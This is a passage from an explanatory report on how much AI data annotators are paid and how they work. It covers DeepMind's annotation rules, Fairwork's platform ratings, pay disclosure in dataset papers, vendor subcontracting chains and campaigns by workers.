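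- pay every worker more than the local living wage, meaning enough to cover a basic but decent standard of living
- run a pilot, which shows how long the task takes and whether the instructions make sense
- choose suitable workers and give them checked instructions or training
- give workers a clear way to contact the researchers.

Staff from five departments, including legal and security, review each plan. Teams can request exceptions to most of the rules, but not to the living wage or the contact channel. DeepMind also decided to use vendors only in regions where workers receive cash, which would have excluded the many MTurk workers who could receive only gift cards.

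Setting the wage was difficult because some platforms told researchers only which country a worker lived in, and living costs can vary widely within a country. Platforms also did not always make it easy to vary pay by location within a project. DeepMind let its researchers use a national average when they had no better figure, which could leave someone in an expensive city earning less than the local living wage.

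Some researchers worried about cost and extra time. DeepMind's leadership concluded that clear rules would save researchers' time and that better data would reduce costs in the long run. The first teams to use the rules were mostly positive about them. These are the opinions of people who buy labels, though. A stronger test would compare annotators' earnings and the accuracy of their labels before and after the rules took effect.

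### How the platforms score

Fairwork, which is based at the University of Oxford and the WZB Berlin Social Science Center, covers a much wider range of companies. Its 2025 ratings score 16 platforms on pay, conditions, contracts, management and representation, with two points available for each. Researchers read the contracts, asked managers for evidence and surveyed 776 workers in 100 countries. These are the results for five platforms that annotators use:

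| Platform | Score out of 10 | Standards met |
|---|---|---|
| Prolific | 5 | payment for all completed work; limits on overwork; health and safety; two contract standards |
| Appen | 3 | limits on overwork; health and safety; freedom of association |
| Remotasks | 2 | limits on overwork; health and safety |
| Clickworker | 1 | payment for all completed work |
| Amazon Mechanical Turk | 0 | none |

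None of the five met Fairwork's standards for fair disciplinary procedures or for paying at least the local minimum wage. A platform without the minimum-wage point may still pay the minimum, because Fairwork awards points only where it finds evidence, and awards this one only to platforms that have already met the standard on payment for completed work. Appen supplied evidence of a minimum-wage policy but got no credit for it because it had not met that earlier standard. Scale AI, which runs Remotasks, told Silva that Fairwork's evaluation "remains overly subjective in key areas".

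High scores also call for some caution. Elharefa, an Egyptian freelancing platform, rose from 1 to 8 after making 14 changes to its terms, but Fairwork warns that someone needs to check whether the new rules benefit workers in practice. Platforms made 56 changes between the two reports, and their written policies have clearly improved since the previous ratings (Fairwork, 2023), when the best score was only 5.

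In Fairwork's survey, 31 per cent of workers had experienced non-payment and 38 per cent late payment. This fits with the low rejection rate in the MTurk logs, since someone who completes thousands of tasks is likely to lose payment for one eventually. The survey covered many kinds of online work, and Fairwork did not design it to be representative.

Fairwork has started to examine outsourcing too. In December, it assessed Appen's annotation business (Fairwork, 2025) and Sama (Fairwork, 2025). It also offers certification for AI supply chains. But a supplier that improves its own practices may still be unable to protect its staff when a client leaves, as happened to Sama four months after its assessment.

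### Publishing what annotators earned

A developer or researcher who publishes a dataset could also publish what the annotators earned. Academic researchers now do this more often. Kunilovskaya and colleagues found that papers on language technology gave no information about pay for 62.5 per cent of annotation tasks in 2018 to 2021, and for 36.7 per cent in 2022 to 2025.

In 2022 the field's main academic association introduced a checklist for authors that includes questions about their annotators. Kunilovskaya and colleagues found no clear jump in the overall quality of reporting afterwards. Reporting had already been improving, and it then improved more slowly.

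Authors have also become only slightly more precise about pay. Among tasks for which they said annotators received money, they gave a specific figure for 64 per cent in the earlier period and 66 per cent in the later one. Some of those figures are totals, such as $500 for the whole job, which are of little use without the number of hours the job took.

*GENDIS* (Koch, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) shows how fuller disclosure lets readers estimate what annotators earned. Nine annotators in India, Kenya and Nigeria labelled how YouTube comments referred to gender. Pay was about $4.40 a day in India, $8.60 in Nigeria and between $10.47 and $13.92 in Kenya. Each annotator labelled 3,200 comments in roughly 10 to 12 hours, or 11 to 14 seconds per comment. If a paid day was eight hours, the nine together earned roughly $90 to $120 for 28,800 labels.

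The pay was not generous, but because it was disclosed, readers can see that doubling it would have cost the project only around $100. Disclosure also keeps readers from misjudging the link between pay and quality. Agreement between annotators was highest in India, where pay was lowest, but the three teams labelled different comments in different languages, so the comparison can't show whether pay affected their work.

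A more useful disclosure would give the amount paid, the median working time including training, the share of work rejected, and each annotator's country and employment status. Most of this would fit in one short table.

### What doubling pay would cost

The same calculation works for preference datasets. *Decoding Alignment* reports that Anthropic's published dataset from 2022 contains about 160,000 comparisons and that Meta collected about 1.4 million for its Llama 2 model. Anthropic's red-teamers could finish at least ten conversations an hour, each with one or more comparisons, so six minutes per comparison is a cautious estimate. Longer answers take more time, and one rater at GlobalLogic had 15 minutes for about 500 words. The table shows how much annotators' total earnings would rise if pay doubled from $15 an hour, the median in AWU-CWA and TechEquity's survey.

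| Dataset | Comparisons | Extra pay at 6 minutes each | Extra pay at 15 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2022 | 160,000 | $240,000 | $600,000 |
| Llama 2 | 1.4 million | $2.1 million | $5.25 million |

These amounts are estimates of what either company would have paid. A university laboratory could not easily find an extra $240,000 and might have to buy half as many labels. Meta could afford $2.1 million, but its managers would still want to know what they would get for the money.

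How much a pay rise adds to a dataset's price depends on how much of that price reaches annotators. On MTurk, Amazon's fee was a percentage of the reward, so doubling the reward doubled the price. Sama charged OpenAI $12.50 an hour for work that earned most annotators no more than $1.44 after tax. If Sama had doubled that pay and passed on only the extra $1.44, the price would have risen by less than 12 per cent. If it had also doubled everything it charged for managers, buildings and profit, OpenAI would have paid $25 an hour. A client that wants to raise wages therefore needs to know what its supplier pays, and should put the new wage in the contract instead of just offering a higher price.

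### What developers say about their vendors

Amazon answered Silva's questions by citing its Supply Chain Standards, which require all suppliers to provide safe working conditions and treat workers with respect. Google has guidelines for the ethical sourcing of data work. Its report on the first Gemini model states that all the data met DeepMind's best practices, which DeepMind based on the Partnership on AI's guidance. Microsoft commissioned or carried out a human rights assessment of its AI supply chain and identified low wages, unpaid labour and unsafe conditions as risks for data workers.

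Anthropic says in its system card for Claude 4 (2025) that it works only with platforms that share its belief in fair and ethical compensation and that follow the wellness standards in its procurement contracts. OpenAI disclosed that it had hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI for its 2022 InstructGPT model, and it reported their ages, education and locations. *Decoding Alignment* found no such details in OpenAI's documents for GPT-4 or later models. Meta's documentation for Llama 4 mentions data from "our vendors" without naming them.

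Outsiders can check that these policies exist, but they usually can't tell whether an annotator on a particular project received a living wage. For instance, nobody outside Google can easily tell whether DeepMind's living-wage rule covers the GlobalLogic raters who started at $16 an hour. To find out, a researcher would need the vendor's name, the contract's pay terms and records of working time. Fairwork had assessed only four of the 30 suppliers that Silva identified, and all four scored below 5.

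Developers already inspect suppliers closely when they think the risk justifies it. Amazon screens the annotation vendors in its cloud marketplace for cybersecurity and checks whether their employees sign non-disclosure agreements. Silva found no sign that the screening covers labour conditions.

### Why standards weaken along a chain of vendors

Suppose a developer pays $30 for an hour of annotation, and the payment passes through three companies that each keep a quarter of what they receive. The annotator gets $12.66, even though each company might regard its own share as reasonable. If the developer pays $5 more and the companies keep the same percentages, only $2.11 of it reaches the annotator.

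A developer's contract usually binds only its direct supplier. That supplier can promise decent conditions for its own staff and then buy extra hours from a subcontractor whose pay records the developer never sees. GlobalLogic's subcontractors, for example, paid super raters much less than GlobalLogic did.

Competition between vendors adds to the problem. According to Silva, a single client can provide between 14 and 48 per cent of a vendor's revenue, while large developers buy from several vendors at once. Telus has told investors that it is a risk if major clients leave or consolidate, since this may lead clients to push for lower prices. A vendor facing such a client has to meet the price and deadline, because the client can see both, but the vendor can cut unpaid training or counselling with much less chance of being caught.

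A developer could reduce this risk by requiring every subcontractor to accept the same wage floor, asking for pay and time records for each project, and letting annotators complain to it directly. DeepMind's contact channel partly does the last of these, although it is meant for raising questions, concerns and technical problems with researchers. These checks cost more with each layer of subcontracting, so a developer that wants its standards met also has a reason to use fewer layers.

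### What workers have won

In 2008 the researchers Lilly Irani and Six Silberman created Turkopticon, a browser extension that let MTurk workers rate requesters' pay, fairness, communication and speed of payment, and showed those ratings to other workers beside the tasks. *Can Reputation Discipline the Gig Economy?* (Benson, Sojourner and Umyarov, 2020) found that workers earned effective wages about 40 per cent higher when they worked for well-rated requesters, because the tasks took less time and were less likely to end in rejection. A good reputation also helped requesters recruit faster, with no loss of quality.

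The ratings therefore gave workers some of the hourly pay information that MTurk did not provide, and rewarded requesters who treated workers well. Turkopticon had less success with Amazon, whose staff met its organisers but gave them no formal say. A similar tool would be less useful on Outlier or Mercor, where workers cannot choose among thousands of requesters, but it could still help them compare platforms.

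The clearest pay rise was the 45 per cent that Appen's US workers won on their Google project. When Google moved the work to other suppliers, the workers could have kept that rise only if Google had committed to having any new supplier pay the same rate.

Other campaigns have not yet led to a known pay agreement. In January 2026, workers at Covalen in Dublin, which provides AI training and other services to Meta, went on strike for union recognition, higher wages and better leave and redundancy terms. Annotators in Kenya have formed the Data Labelers Association to press for better conditions. The recent Kenyan ruling on union rights may strengthen the position of annotators employed by outsourcing firms. Fairwork credited six platforms, including Appen and Upwork, with recognising freedom of association or having an acceptable way to resolve disputes, but found none that bargained collectively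 with workers.

Secrecy agreements make organising harder because annotators who don't know what they may disclose are likely to say nothing. AWU-CWA and TechEquity want AI companies and their contractors to let workers organise without fear of breaking these agreements. A developer could do much of this at almost no cost by stating in its vendor contracts that confidentiality covers its models and data but not annotators' pay and working conditions.
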